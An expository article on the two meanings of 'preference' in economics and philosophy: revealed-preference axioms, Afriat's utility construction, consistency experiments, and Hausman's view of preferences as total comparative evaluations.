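# Preference as a ranking read off choices and preference as comparative evaluation

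## What are the two meanings of "preference"?

In economics, decision theory and moral philosophy, a preference is an agent's ranking of one thing above another. Economists use preferences to predict demand, decision theorists state the rules of rational choice as conditions on preferences, and some moral philosophers hold that a person's life goes well when she gets what she prefers. The word has two meanings in these fields.

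Suppose a host offers a guest tea or coffee, and she takes tea. If we record this choice along with others she makes, a pattern may appear, such as taking tea whenever the alternative is coffee and coffee whenever the alternative is water. "She prefers tea to coffee" can be shorthand for part of that pattern. We can also explain her choice by saying that she thinks better of tea than of coffee and took tea because of that. In this sense, "she prefers tea to coffee" describes a state she was in before she chose, and would have been in even if the host had offered nothing.

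The first description is of preference in the revealed sense, or a *choice ordering*, which is a ranking of options that only summarises actual or possible choices. The second is of preference in the evaluative sense, or a *comparative evaluation*, which is a state of an agent that ranks one option above another and helps to produce choice. Usually both descriptions fit the same choice of tea. But a guest who picked tea by tossing a coin made a recorded choice without ranking tea above the alternatives. People can also rank options without ever choosing between them. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein 2023) points out that someone may have preferences among the pictures in a museum she will never visit, or about what she would have done had she lived 3,000 years ago.

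That book is an economics textbook, yet it treats preference as a mental attitude, so the two meanings do not divide neatly between economists and philosophers. Thoma writes in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that most philosophers of decision take preferences to be mental states that do not reduce to choice, but that the behavioural reading is still common in economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), however, reports that a psychological reading now seems to dominate in economics too, though some prominent economists insist that their theory does not address mental processes.

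### Options, menus and rankings

An *option* is something an agent can choose, under some description. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) discusses a case of Thoma's in which an agent drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. She has reversed herself if the options are just "coffee" and "tea", but not if they are "coffee on a quiet day", "tea before a meeting" and so on. Deciding which differences make for different options is called the *individuation of options*, and none of the formal conditions below settles how to do it.

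A *menu* is the set of options available on one occasion of choice. To rank options, decision theorists usually start from *weak preference*, written A ≽ B and read "A is at least as good as B" by the agent's lights. Two further relations follow from it. The agent *strictly prefers* A to B when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not; she is *indifferent* when both hold. Two conditions turn these pairwise comparisons into a ranking:

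- *Completeness*: for any options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

How plausible completeness is depends on the meaning of "preference". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) observes that if preferences merely represent choices, an agent who has to choose something satisfies completeness automatically. If preferences are judgements that one option is better than another, they may be incomplete. The entry's example is a choice between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. An official who has to fund one or the other will make a choice, but that choice doesn't establish whether she judged one better or the two equally good.

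Transitivity can fail on either reading. Osborne and Rubinstein put 36 questions online, each asking for a comparison between two of nine holiday packages. Of roughly 1,300 people who answered, only 15 per cent did so without violating transitivity. Some violations came from wording: two of the packages were the same weekend in Paris with its features listed in a different order, and the order affected how people compared it with a third package. Osborne and Rubinstein also remark that people tend to be embarrassed when shown such inconsistencies, and revise their answers. This suggests people accept transitivity as a standard for their evaluations even when they don't meet it.

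A record of choices can be written formally as a *choice function*, which lists the option or options an agent picks from every menu she might face. Osborne and Rubinstein define a version with one pick per menu, without mentioning preference, and then ask when a ranking fits it. With tea, coffee and water, four menus offer more than one option (three pairs and the full set), so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible choice functions. Only six fit a ranking, one for each way of putting the three drinks in strict order. An agent who takes tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea has one of the other eighteen. She always makes a choice, but no ranking of the three drinks fits all her choices.

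The count depends on requiring the chosen option to be the *single* best one on the menu. If it only had to be among the best, a ranking that ties every option would fit any record of choices.

### Putting numbers on a ranking

A *utility function* represents a ranking of options by assigning each option a number, so that A's number is at least as high as B's exactly when A ≽ B. Every complete and transitive ranking of a finite set of options has such a function. We can build one by giving the worst option (or options, if several tie) the number 1, the worst of what remains the number 2, and so on. For the guest, this gives water 1, coffee 2 and tea 3.

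Any other numbers in the same order would have done as well. Giving tea 3 and coffee 1 means the same as giving tea 300 and coffee 1, namely that tea ranks above coffee. Utility of this kind is *ordinal* and does not measure enjoyment. Earlier economists thought of utility as an amount of pleasure and derived preferences from it. Economists now start from preferences and use utility to represent them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this reversal to Vilfredo Pareto, who argued around 1909 that nobody could measure pleasure accurately enough and that social scientists should make do with the order.

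The sizes of the numbers, and not just their order, matter once we also use them to rank gambles. Suppose the host offers a choice between a cup of coffee and a closed flask that holds tea with probability 1/4 and water otherwise. The standard theory values a gamble at its *expected utility*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Let water be 0 and coffee 1. If tea is 3, the flask is worth 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 0 = 0.75, less than the coffee. If tea is 300, the flask is worth 75, far more than the coffee. Both assignments rank the drinks in the same order, but only the second ranks the flask above the coffee.

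Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed using the agent's own attitude to gambles to fix the distances between the numbers. We vary the chance that the flask holds tea rather than water until she is indifferent between the flask and coffee. If this happens at 3/4, and water has utility 0 and tea has utility 1, then coffee has utility 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4, three quarters of the way from water to tea. Von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944) supported the procedure with a *representation theorem*, a proof that an agent whose preferences meet certain axioms can be described as maximising some utility function. Their axioms are completeness, transitivity and some further conditions on gambles, and an agent who meets them can be described as maximising the function's expected value. The zero and the unit remain arbitrary, as with temperature scales, so if *u* represents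 her preferences, *au* + *b* does too for any positive *a*. Comparisons between two people's utilities still have no meaning without further assumptions.

The theorem starts from a preference relation, and the proof is the same whether an economist read that relation off choices or the agent reported it after reflection. So we cannot learn from the mathematics what the numbers refer to. Buchak's *Decision Theory* describes two disagreements about this. Some philosophers hold that preferences define the utility function, others that they are only the means of discovering it. Those who think preferences define it also disagree about whether it is just a convenient notation or refers to something psychologically real, such as strength of desire.

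Engineers use similar numbers to design machines. An *optimizer* is a system built or trained to select what scores highest on some measure. In reinforcement learning, engineers train a system by giving it numerical feedback on its behaviour. The *reward function* is the rule that gives a number for each step the system takes, and a *policy* is the rule, written or learned, that maps the system's situation to its action. Researchers also use revealed preference, under the name *inverse reinforcement learning*, to infer such numbers from human behaviour. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) notes that they estimate a person's "reward function" from what she does, assuming that she is at least roughly rational.

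### Three claims called "revealed preference"

That name covers more than one claim, and Beck separates three.

Revealed preference theory is a research programme. It grew out of the economist Paul Samuelson's attempt in 1938 to rid demand theory of utility, but it became a set of techniques for constructing utility functions from choice data. A researcher can use these techniques regardless of what she thinks preferences are.

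It is also the thesis that economists should use only people's choices as evidence, and not verbal reports, psychological experiments or brain scans. Beck finds this hard to defend as long as economic models seem to refer to beliefs and preferences, because choices are plainly not the only evidence about either.

On this view, a preference in economics is just a pattern of choice. Saying that the guest prefers tea to coffee means only that she would choose tea in some circumstances where coffee was available.

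The dispute is about this last thesis, which Beck calls *behaviourism* and argues against. The thesis about evidence does not entail behaviourism, since someone might think that preferences are mental states and still trust only choices as a guide to them, because people can easily say things they don't mean. But behaviourism does support the thesis about evidence. If preferences were only patterns of choice, there would be nothing behind the choices for a questionnaire or a scanner to detect, and using only choice data would no longer look arbitrary.

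Behaviourism in this form is a claim only about what economists mean by "preference" in their work. Beck imagines a behaviourist economist telling a waiter that she prefers red wine to white. She may well mean that she values the red more. She contradicts herself only if she means the same thing by "prefers" in her models, and she says she does not. The fact that people have likes and dislikes is therefore no objection to her view. An opponent has to show that the word must mean more than a pattern of choices in the explanations and predictions economists actually give.

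Her main opponents are *mentalists*, who hold that preferences are real mental states and that choices give evidence of them. *Functionalism* holds that what makes something a particular mental state is its causal role, whatever it is made of. Beck counts it as a version of mentalism, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it apart from both camps because it neither reduces preferences to behaviour nor treats them as intrinsically mental. This classification matters little for humans, who everyone agrees have minds, but it does matter for machines, plants and institutions. The mentalists the encyclopedia describes deny that these have preferences, even where their behaviour can be described as choice, whereas a functionalist has no reason to rule them out in advance.

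### Desire, welfare and intention

Desire is the closest of several states that are easily mistaken for comparative evaluation. On roughly the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, someone who desires tea will typically make herself a cup, and will feel the urge to if she cannot have one straight away. This account does not require her to compare tea with anything else. A preference always compares two options, and someone can prefer one to the other while wanting neither, as when a patient prefers a morning at the dentist to an afternoon there.

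Franklin and colleagues suggest, roughly, that preferences can be built out of desires by comparing the desires' strengths. But they also cite evidence that people judge an object differently when they compare it with another than when they rate it alone, which casts doubt on the idea that comparison only registers strengths that already exist. *Preferences vs. Desires* (Schulz 2015) asks whether preferences or desires are more fundamental. Schulz argues that neither the structure of rational choice theory nor computational efficiency can settle the question, but he leans towards preferences because they make certain observed patterns of decision easier to explain.

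Preferring something is also different from judging it better for oneself. The guest may think she would enjoy the coffee more and still take tea, because another visitor is fond of coffee and only one cup is left. All things considered, she ranks taking the tea higher. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, includes "all things considered" in his definition of preference. People's choices reflect their concern for others, their views about justice and their commitments to tradition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that one cannot tie preference closely to both choice and welfare. The formal theory does not tie preference to welfare. By the definition in Osborne and Rubinstein, a person who consistently picks whatever causes her the most pain is choosing rationally.

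Intention also differs from preference, because it settles what the agent is going to do. A person can prefer that it had been sunny yesterday, but she cannot intend it. Philosophers disagree about what intentions consist of, and the overview in PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* mentions some who deny that they reduce to desires, or to desires combined with beliefs. Whatever intentions consist of, an agent can form one without a strict preference. Faced with two identical tins of tea, the host decides on the left one and opens it. Someone recording his choices would write "left, when right was available", just as they would record the choice of the guest who took tea.

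## How is a preference ranking read off choices?

If we could watch the guest choose from every menu of drinks, we could check her choices against each possible ranking and see which one fits. Economists usually have much less data, such as a list of what someone bought over a few months and at what prices. The methods they use on such lists came from a long effort to remove quantities nobody could observe from the theory of demand.

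Pareto had already replaced amounts of pleasure with an order, and in 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen rebuilt the theory of demand on the assumption that a consumer ranks bundles of goods, without measuring how much she enjoys them. A ranking in someone's head is no easier to observe than her pleasure, so in 1938 Samuelson proposed to derive the same predictions from a restriction on purchases alone, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis".

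Scholars disagree about whether this made Samuelson a behaviourist. The philosopher Francesco Guala describes the dispute in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*. Most readers once considered Samuelson one, but Philippe Mongin argues that he never meant to replace the theory of rankings, and Ivan Moscati argues that he was never a committed behaviourist. Guala adds that the phrase "revealed preference" is not in the 1938 article. Samuelson introduced it ten years later, and the word "revealed" suggests that choices are evidence of something else. His restriction on purchases works the same way under either reading.

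### The weak axiom

A buyer chooses a bundle of two goods, where (2,4) means two units of the first good and four of the second. If she buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, the bundle she bought is *revealed preferred* to the other. Samuelson's restriction, now called the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, is that no two bundles may each be revealed preferred to the other.

Suppose Anna and Bea each shop twice, at different prices, and each has only the money she actually spends.

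| Prices | Cost of (2,4) | Cost of (4,2) | Anna buys | Bea buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 10 | 8 | (2,4) | (4,2) |
| (2,1) | 8 | 10 | (4,2) | (2,4) |

Anna violates the axiom. On each trip she buys more of whichever good is more expensive, spending 10 on one bundle when the other would have cost 8. So (2,4) is revealed preferred to (4,2), and (4,2) is revealed preferred to (2,4).

Bea makes the same two purchases the other way round. On each trip she spends 8, and the other bundle would have cost 10. She never turned down a bundle she bought on the other trip, so her purchases cannot conflict, and we can't infer from them which bundle she ranks higher.

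### Longer cycles and ties

The weak axiom does not imply everything that the theory of rankings implies about demand, because an inconsistency can involve more than two purchases. Suppose a customer has 2 to spend each day. On Monday tea costs 2, coffee 1 and water 3, and she buys tea. On Tuesday coffee costs 2, water 1 and tea 3, and she buys coffee. On Wednesday water costs 2, tea 1 and coffee 3, and she buys water. Tea is revealed preferred to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. These choices still satisfy the weak axiom, because no two drinks are revealed preferred to each other. Each day, she could not afford the drink whose rejection would have produced a direct reversal.

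Hendrik Houthakker closed this gap in 1950 with the *strong axiom*, which rules out any chain of revealed preferences among different bundles that leads back to where it started. As Beck explains, Houthakker showed that restrictions on choice alone could reproduce everything the theory of rankings implied about demand. The strong axiom adds to the weak axiom only when there are three or more goods, because with two the weak axiom already rules out every inconsistency.

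Both axioms are too strict about ties. If tea and coffee cost the same, someone who buys tea one day and coffee the next violates both axioms, because she could have afforded either drink each day. But she may like them equally. The *generalised axiom* allows for this by forbidding a cycle of revealed preferences only if, somewhere in the cycle, the buyer passed up a bundle *strictly* cheaper than the one she bought.

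A ranking that ties everything would fit any purchases, as it would fit any choices from menus, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah note in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024). So economists assume that the buyer can always improve a bundle by changing it slightly, for instance by adding a little more of something. Under this assumption, the price difference means that Anna cannot be indifferent between the two bundles. When she spent 10 on (2,4), she could have bought (4,2) and used the remaining 2 to improve it. If her purchase was the best she could afford, she must rank (2,4) strictly above (4,2), but her other trip implies the opposite.

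### Building the utility function

A buyer who maximises an increasing utility function cannot violate the generalised axiom, because the bundle that starts the cycle would need a higher utility than itself. Sydney Afriat proved the surprising converse in 1967. He showed that any finite list of purchases satisfying the axiom fits some utility function, and how to construct one.

Number the purchases, and let *p*ₜ be the prices and *x*ₜ the bundle on occasion *t*, with *p*·*x* for the cost of *x* at prices *p*. Afriat's method looks for a number *u*ₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*

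*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ (*p*ₜ·*x*ₛ − *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ).

Here *u*ₜ is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion *t*, and λₜ can be read as the utility of an extra unit of money on that occasion. The inequality limits how much better another bundle can be, given how much more it would have cost at the time. Such numbers exist exactly when the purchases satisfy the generalised axiom, and a computer can quickly find them or establish that there are none. The utility of any bundle *x*, bought or not, is then the lowest of the values *u*ₜ + λₜ (*p*ₜ·*x* − *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ).

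For Bea we need *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ + 2λ₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ + 2λ₂, because on each trip the other bundle cost 2 more. Setting both *u*'s to 8 and both λ's to 1 satisfies the inequalities and gives

*U*(*a*,*b*) = the smaller of *a* + 2*b* and 2*a* + *b*.

Both of her bundles get utility 8. On her trip at prices (1,2) she had 8 to spend, so *a* + 2*b* could not exceed 8, and no bundle she could afford had utility above 8. The same holds at prices (2,1). On each of Anna's trips, the other bundle cost 2 less than the one she bought, so the signs change and the inequalities become *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ − 2λ₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − 2λ₂. These have no solution, because each *u* would have to be smaller than the other.

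We could also have set *u*₂ to 9 for Bea and left the other numbers alone. The inequalities still hold, but the new function ranks (2,4) above (4,2), where the earlier one ties them. Another choice of numbers ranks (4,2) above (2,4). So several different rankings fit her purchases, not just one ranking that can be labeled with different numbers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) presents Afriat's construction as a way to recover an agent's utility function, and notes that the function is only ordinal and is not unique.

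Some features of the function also come from the method itself. Afriat's functions are always concave, which roughly means that the buyer never prefers two extreme bundles to a mixture of them, so their concavity is not a discovery about consumers. According to *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019), concave utility has the same empirical content as the much looser assumption that a buyer can always improve her bundle slightly. With linear budgets and finitely many purchases, no data could support one against the other.

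### Measuring the failures

Real shopping records often violate the generalised axiom, some more severely than others. Afriat therefore proposed a measure that economists call the *critical cost efficiency index*. It uses a number *e* between 0 and 1, and a purchased bundle counts as revealed preferred to another only if the other would have cost no more than *e* times what the buyer spent. Lowering *e* from 1 first discards comparisons in which the other bundle would have saved the buyer little. The index is the highest *e* at which no violation remains.

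On each of Anna's two trips, she spent 10 and passed up a bundle that cost 8. If *e* is above 0.8, then 8 is strictly less than 10*e*, so both of her strict comparisons still hold and together violate the generalised axiom. When *e* is 0.8, the two amounts are equal, which leaves a cycle of ties that the axiom permits, so her index is 0.8. This means some utility function ranks each of her purchases at least as high as everything that cost at least 20 per cent less.

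We can also measure how much money a trader could take from Anna. He buys (2,4) for 8 at prices (2,1) and sells it to her for 10 at prices (1,2). He buys (4,2) for 8 at prices (1,2) and sells it to her for 10 at prices (2,1). He gains 4 of the 20 she spends, which is again 20 per cent. Economists call this measure the *money pump index*.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) warns that Afriat's index can equal 1 even though the generalised axiom fails, if one of the comparisons is an exact tie in cost. Suppose a buyer takes (2,4) at prices (1,1), where (4,2) also costs 6, and then, like Anna, buys (4,2) at prices (2,1). She has violated the axiom, since (2,4) was strictly cheaper when she bought (4,2). But with any *e* below 1, however slightly, the tie at prices (1,1) no longer counts and the cycle disappears, so her index is 1.

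### Menus without prices

The same idea applies to choices other than purchases. The economist Amartya Sen formulated two conditions for a choice function over a finite set of options. The function may select more than one option when the agent would take any of them.

- *Condition alpha*: if she picks an option from a menu, she also picks it from any smaller menu that still contains it.
- *Condition beta*: if she picks two options from a menu, then from any larger menu containing that one she picks both of them or neither.

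Heights make these conditions intuitive. The tallest building in a country is also the tallest in its own city, and if two buildings tie for tallest in the city, either both are the tallest in the country or neither is. Any agent who chooses by a complete and transitive ranking satisfies both conditions. The theorem is that, conversely, if an agent's choices satisfy alpha and beta, there is a complete and transitive ranking such that she always picks whatever is top-ranked on the menu.

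The proof defines A ≽ B to mean that she picks A from the menu {A, B}, perhaps along with B. This relation is complete because she always picks something. To show that it is transitive, suppose A ≽ B and B ≽ C, and consider the menu {A, B, C}. If she picks C there, then by alpha she also picks C from {B, C}. She picks B from that pair too, since B ≽ C, so by beta she also picks B from the full menu. If she picks B from the full menu, the same reasoning applied to {A, B} shows that she also picks A from it. So whatever she picks from the full menu, A is among her picks, and by alpha she picks A from {A, C}, so A ≽ C. A similar argument shows that on a menu of any size she picks exactly the top-ranked options.

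Alpha and beta explain why six of the 24 possible choice functions for tea, coffee and water correspond to rankings. Beta holds automatically because she picks only one drink from each menu. Alpha requires her pick from the full menu to be her pick from both pairs that contain it, which leaves open only her choice between the other two drinks. With three possible picks from the full menu and two from the remaining pair, six choice functions satisfy both conditions.

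Testing the two conditions requires records that an observer may not have. Alpha compares a menu with its parts, so an observer who has seen only some menus may find nothing to compare. If she has recorded only choices between pairs of tea, coffee and water, an agent whose choices run in a circle satisfies alpha, though no ranking fits them. When records are incomplete, we have to look for cycles, as with purchases, and Dziewulski and colleagues describe a version of the generalised axiom that works for any collection of menus. Beta also requires records with more than one pick from a menu, but people normally take one thing on a single occasion. To tell indifference from strict preference, an observer has to watch the agent choose from the same menu repeatedly, or ask the agent. It is also unclear whether a sensible agent must satisfy alpha, and Sen later gave cases of polite guests who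 do not.

### Gambles

Anna and Bea know what they are buying, but the outcomes of gambles are uncertain, so the method has to be extended to cover choices among them. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people value a gamble by its expected utility and that the utility of wealth is its logarithm. On this proposal, an even chance of ending up with $50 or $150 is worth $86.60 for certain, which fits the common dislike of risk. But as Buchak observes, Bernoulli gave everyone the same utility function, and people may well get different amounts of satisfaction from the same sum. They also may not know their own utility functions.

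Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem avoids this problem by starting from each person's preferences between gambles with stated probabilities. Besides completeness and transitivity, the theorem assumes a condition called *independence*. If an agent prefers A to B, she must also prefer a gamble that gives A with some probability and C otherwise to one that gives B with the same probability and C otherwise. Suppose the guest takes tea over coffee, but takes an even chance of coffee or water over an even chance of tea or water. Her choices satisfy alpha and beta, but no utilities for the three drinks make them fit expected utility, because the chance of water adds the same amount to both gambles. Another condition, *continuity*, ensures there is always a point of indifference, like the one between the coffee and the flask, that fixes the distances between utilities.

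Outside casinos, people rarely know the probabilities. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives them from preferences as well. His example is a cook who has broken five eggs into a bowl and does not know whether the sixth is rotten. Savage treats breaking it into the bowl as an *act*, which assigns an outcome to each way the world might be. Here the outcomes are a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined one if it is rotten. We can find out which events the agent treats as more probable by comparing bets with the same prize. If she prefers a bet that pays £10 if the egg is good to one that pays £10 if it is rotten, she treats the egg as more likely to be good. Savage proved that if her preferences between acts meet his axioms, she has exactly one probability function, and a utility function fixed except for its zero and unit, such that she always prefers the act with the higher expected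 utility.

Savage's result requires the agent to rank every possible act. He counts any assignment of outcomes to states as an act, including one that yields a perfect omelette if the egg is rotten and a ruined one if it is good. No cook has ever faced that option, so her ranking of it cannot be read off her past choices, and it isn't obvious what would settle what she *would* choose. Economists who work with real data therefore use finite tests like Afriat's, which now exist for expected utility both with stated probabilities and with the agent's own.

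### Testing people

A consistency test is informative only if an inconsistent person would probably fail it. Suppose a buyer has 10 to spend at each of the two price pairs that Anna faced, and picks a point on each budget line at random. She violates the axiom only if each choice falls in the third of its line that she could also have afforded at the other prices. The probability is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so she passes eight times out of nine.

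The test becomes even weaker with more goods. In an example from Crawford and Tian's *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026), about 82 per cent of the possible pairs of purchases are consistent when there are two goods, and about 95 per cent when there are three. They prove that for a fixed number of purchases the inconsistent share shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices keep varying and do not become extreme. This is because a violation requires the buyer to concentrate her spending on particular goods, and with many goods there are far more ways to spread money thinly than to concentrate it. Their measure weights all ways of spending equally, whereas real shoppers favour some over others, so it shows how demanding the axiom is, not how often people would violate it. Even so, a consistent record of a hundred products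 over a few weeks is weak evidence that anyone was maximising.

Experimenters can avoid this problem by using two goods and many budgets. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, did so with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant saw a line on a screen and chose a position on it, which set how many points went into a blue account and how many into a red one. The slope of the line acted as a price, fixing how many points in one account she gave up for each point in the other. The computer selected one of the two accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. The experimenters paid out one round chosen at random, at a quarter of a euro per point.

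The average efficiency index was 0.881, so budgets would have had to shrink by about 12 per cent to remove the average participant's violations. For comparison, Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 participants who chose at random, and these averaged 0.659 and all violated the axiom. Of the real participants, 22.8 per cent had no violations and 45.2 per cent scored above 0.95, a threshold that the economist Hal Varian had suggested. The threshold is a convention, and the theory does not specify what score is close enough to maximising.

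Younger, richer and more educated people scored higher on average. Among households with wealth data, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more wealth, after adjustment for income, education and other characteristics. Choi and colleagues concluded that the index measures an ability to make good decisions both in the experiment and outside it.

A person can be perfectly consistent and still choose badly. Someone who puts all her points in the blue account every time gets an index of 1, because she can be described as maximising the number of blue points. But the two accounts are equally likely to pay out, so whenever blue is more expensive, putting everything in red would give her the same chance of a larger sum. To catch such behaviour, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with their mirror image, in which the two accounts and their prices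 are swapped, and recalculated the index. The average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether consistency carries over between settings. The researchers had two years of purchase records for regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China, and invited 1,055 of them to a similar experiment with 22 rounds. For the supermarket, they calculated each customer's monthly purchases of meat and vegetables and the average prices she faced. The mean index was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but customers' scores in the two settings were uncorrelated. In a second experiment with 302 people, scores on tasks about risk, sharing money and buying food did correlate, with coefficients between 0.25 and 0.41.

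This counts against treating the index as a measure of a single general ability, although it doesn't explain away the association with wealth in the Netherlands. The supermarket scores may also measure something else. Chen and colleagues kept each customer's budgets fixed, shuffled her spending shares between months, and checked whether her actual choices scored better than the shuffled ones. By the usual 5 per cent standard, 77 per cent of participants passed as approximate maximisers in the experiment, but only 23 per cent did in the supermarket. A likely reason is that many people divide their spending in much the same way every month, so shuffling makes little difference. A household's needs also change with the season and with dinner guests, which can make its choices look inconsistent when they aren't mistakes.

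### Maximising as a description

Someone who always divides their spending in the same proportions can satisfy the generalised axiom without comparing bundles. Choi and colleagues note that participants may handle a complicated problem with a simple rule, and that the ranking we then read off their choices may not be their real one. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Geoffroy de Clippel and others in which many people whose choices fitted a utility function were following rules of thumb that mimicked one.

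Bea may simply divide her money equally between the two goods, without asking whether she would like another bundle more. At prices (1,2) she buys (4,2), spending 4 on each good, and at prices (2,1) she again spends 4 on each. At any prices and budget, this rule leads to the same purchases as maximising the product of the two quantities. By Afriat's theorem, a utility function fits her purchases, and it would fit them equally well if she had compared every bundle she could afford. Economists such as Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who want to keep their theory separate from psychology, can accept this, since both accounts of Bea predict the same purchases. But we cannot find out how she chooses by recording more of her purchases.

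## What is a comparative evaluation?

Bea evaluates the bundles she can afford if she compares them and buys the one she thinks best, but she may not be evaluating anything if she just splits her money in half. Philosophers disagree about what the difference is. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, approaches the question by distinguishing four things English speakers mean by "prefer". His dog prefers ground beef to dry food in the sense that the dog enjoys it more. A waiter who asks whether Jill would prefer the soup or the salad only wants to know which she chooses. People who say that affirmative action involves racial preferences mean that it gives some candidates a better chance, whatever anyone thinks of them. When Margaret Thatcher preferred one policy to another, she judged it better.

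Hausman calls a judgement like Thatcher's a comparative evaluation. He argues that preferences in economics mostly are, and should be, comparative evaluations that include everything the agent considers relevant.

### Five axioms

His argument starts from the conditions that economists impose on preferences, and asks what sort of state could meet them. Textbooks usually state only completeness and transitivity as axioms. In a later reply to his critics, *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024), Hausman adds three that economists also rely on in practice:

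- *Context independence*: whether the agent prefers A to B does not vary with the context or with what else is available.
- *Stability*: her preferences stay largely the same over the period the economist is studying.
- *Choice determination*: she never chooses one option when she knows she could have another that she prefers, and if she prefers one available option to all the rest, and knows it is available, she chooses it.

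Hausman claims that preferences must be the kind of thing that *could* satisfy these axioms. The axioms do not define preference, since someone with gaps in her ranking still has preferences.

He draws two conclusions from choice determination. First, preferences motivate. If Jill prefers an option to all the others and knows she can have it, she chooses it, so a preference cannot be an opinion that leaves her unmoved. Second, preferences include every influence on choice apart from beliefs and constraints. If Jill's scruples could change her choice without changing her preferences, her preferences would not determine her choice. In *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism*, Hausman (2011) says that under the economists' concept, nothing competes with preferences in determining choices.

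Completeness and transitivity imply that preferences rank options, which wants and wishes need not do. Both conditions are also hard to satisfy. If someone did have a complete and transitive ranking, Hausman thinks the only plausible explanation would be that she had somehow settled the conflicts between a huge number of considerations, though very precise gut feelings could conceivably produce such a ranking too.

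Context independence affects what counts as an option. If someone prefers bread to cereal only when there is butter, "bread when there is butter" has to be a separate option. The number of options grows quickly as more such distinctions are added. In Hausman's example, whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on whether he has had a large dinner, has an upset stomach, is on a diet, or might drip on an elegant suit. These four considerations, each either present or absent, give 16 situations. With one or two scoops in each, there are 32 options and 496 pairs to compare. To be sure of leaving nothing out, we would have to describe each option as a complete state of the world.

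People don't have attitudes to options described in that much detail, which is why Thoma denies that the preferences in decision theory are mental states. Hausman treats the requirement as an idealisation, like the other axioms. Someone buying a car may have a complete and transitive ranking of the few models on her shortlist, and it may stay the same until she buys one. We learn little about what a preference is from its stability, but economists need stable preferences to predict this month's purchases from last month's.

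### Subjective, total, comparative

Hausman's full definition is that preferences are *subjective total comparative evaluations*. They are "comparative" because they rank options against each other, and "subjective" because the agent ranks the options as she understands them. Lehtinen (2013), in *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations*, explains that only the person choosing ultimately knows what she takes the options and their consequences to be. If the guest thinks a pot of decaffeinated coffee is ordinary coffee, she ranks it as ordinary coffee. Lehtinen also takes "evaluation" to mean something closer to a judgement than to a feeling.

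"Total" contrasts with "partial". Jill could rank holidays by how much she would enjoy them, or by how much they would benefit her uncle. Each ranking is partial unless nothing else matters to her. Partial evaluations can conflict. Thatcher might have opposed government health care on ideological grounds but favoured strengthening the National Health Service on political ones, and she would then have had to weigh the two to reach a total ranking. A total ranking need not be well informed or carefully considered, and parts of it may rest on a whim.

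Hausman uses "total" to describe the considerations behind a ranking, not the number of options in it. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, seems to take the word to mean that the agent can compare every pair of options. He objects that this ability is not part of the concept of preference, and Hausman agrees.

A total evaluation also differs from an *overall* one. Suppose the guest would enjoy coffee more than tea, but the only coffee in the house comes from a company she boycotts because it mistreats its workers, so she takes the tea. In everyday speech we might say that she preferred the coffee but acted on principle. Preference in this sense is an overall evaluation. It can combine considerations such as taste, price and health, but it leaves out others, such as moral commitments, that can outweigh it. In Hausman's sense, her commitment helps to determine her ranking,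 so she preferred the tea. Both descriptions give the same account of what she did and why, but only the everyday one implies that she acted against her preference.

### One concept or several

Sen accepts that people can act against their preferences out of commitment. In 1977 he complained that economists give each person a single ranking and expect it to describe her choices, represent her welfare, reflect her interests and summarise what she thinks should be done. He said that someone who could not tell these apart would be a fool. In Sen's view, economists mainly confuse two meanings of "preferred", which are "better for the person" and "chosen". Pettit endorses this distinction in *Preference, deliberation and satisfaction*.

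Scholars disagree about what Sen wanted economists to do about it. In *Taking Preferences Seriously*, Decancq reads him as defending several concepts of preference at once, to discourage an overly simple view of evaluation and choice. Lehtinen points out that Sen never explicitly proposed giving each person several utility functions.

Hausman agrees that the distinctions matter, but he would keep one concept of preference, the total ranking, and treat welfare and commitment as things that a ranking may depend on. He thinks economists need neither of Sen's two meanings. A person can prefer something without thinking it better for herself, as the guest showed when she left the last cup of coffee for another visitor. Preferring something also differs from choosing it, because what people choose depends on their beliefs as well as their preferences.

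Lehtinen summarises Hausman's four reasons for using this concept of preference. It matches what economists do, it separates what preferences are from what they depend on, and it roughly fits everyday usage. The fourth reason, which Lehtinen thinks is the most important, is that game theory and expected utility theory can predict and explain choices only if preferences are total. The claim about everyday usage is the weakest of the four, since Hausman accepts in 2024 that most non-economists think of preferences as competing with other motives.

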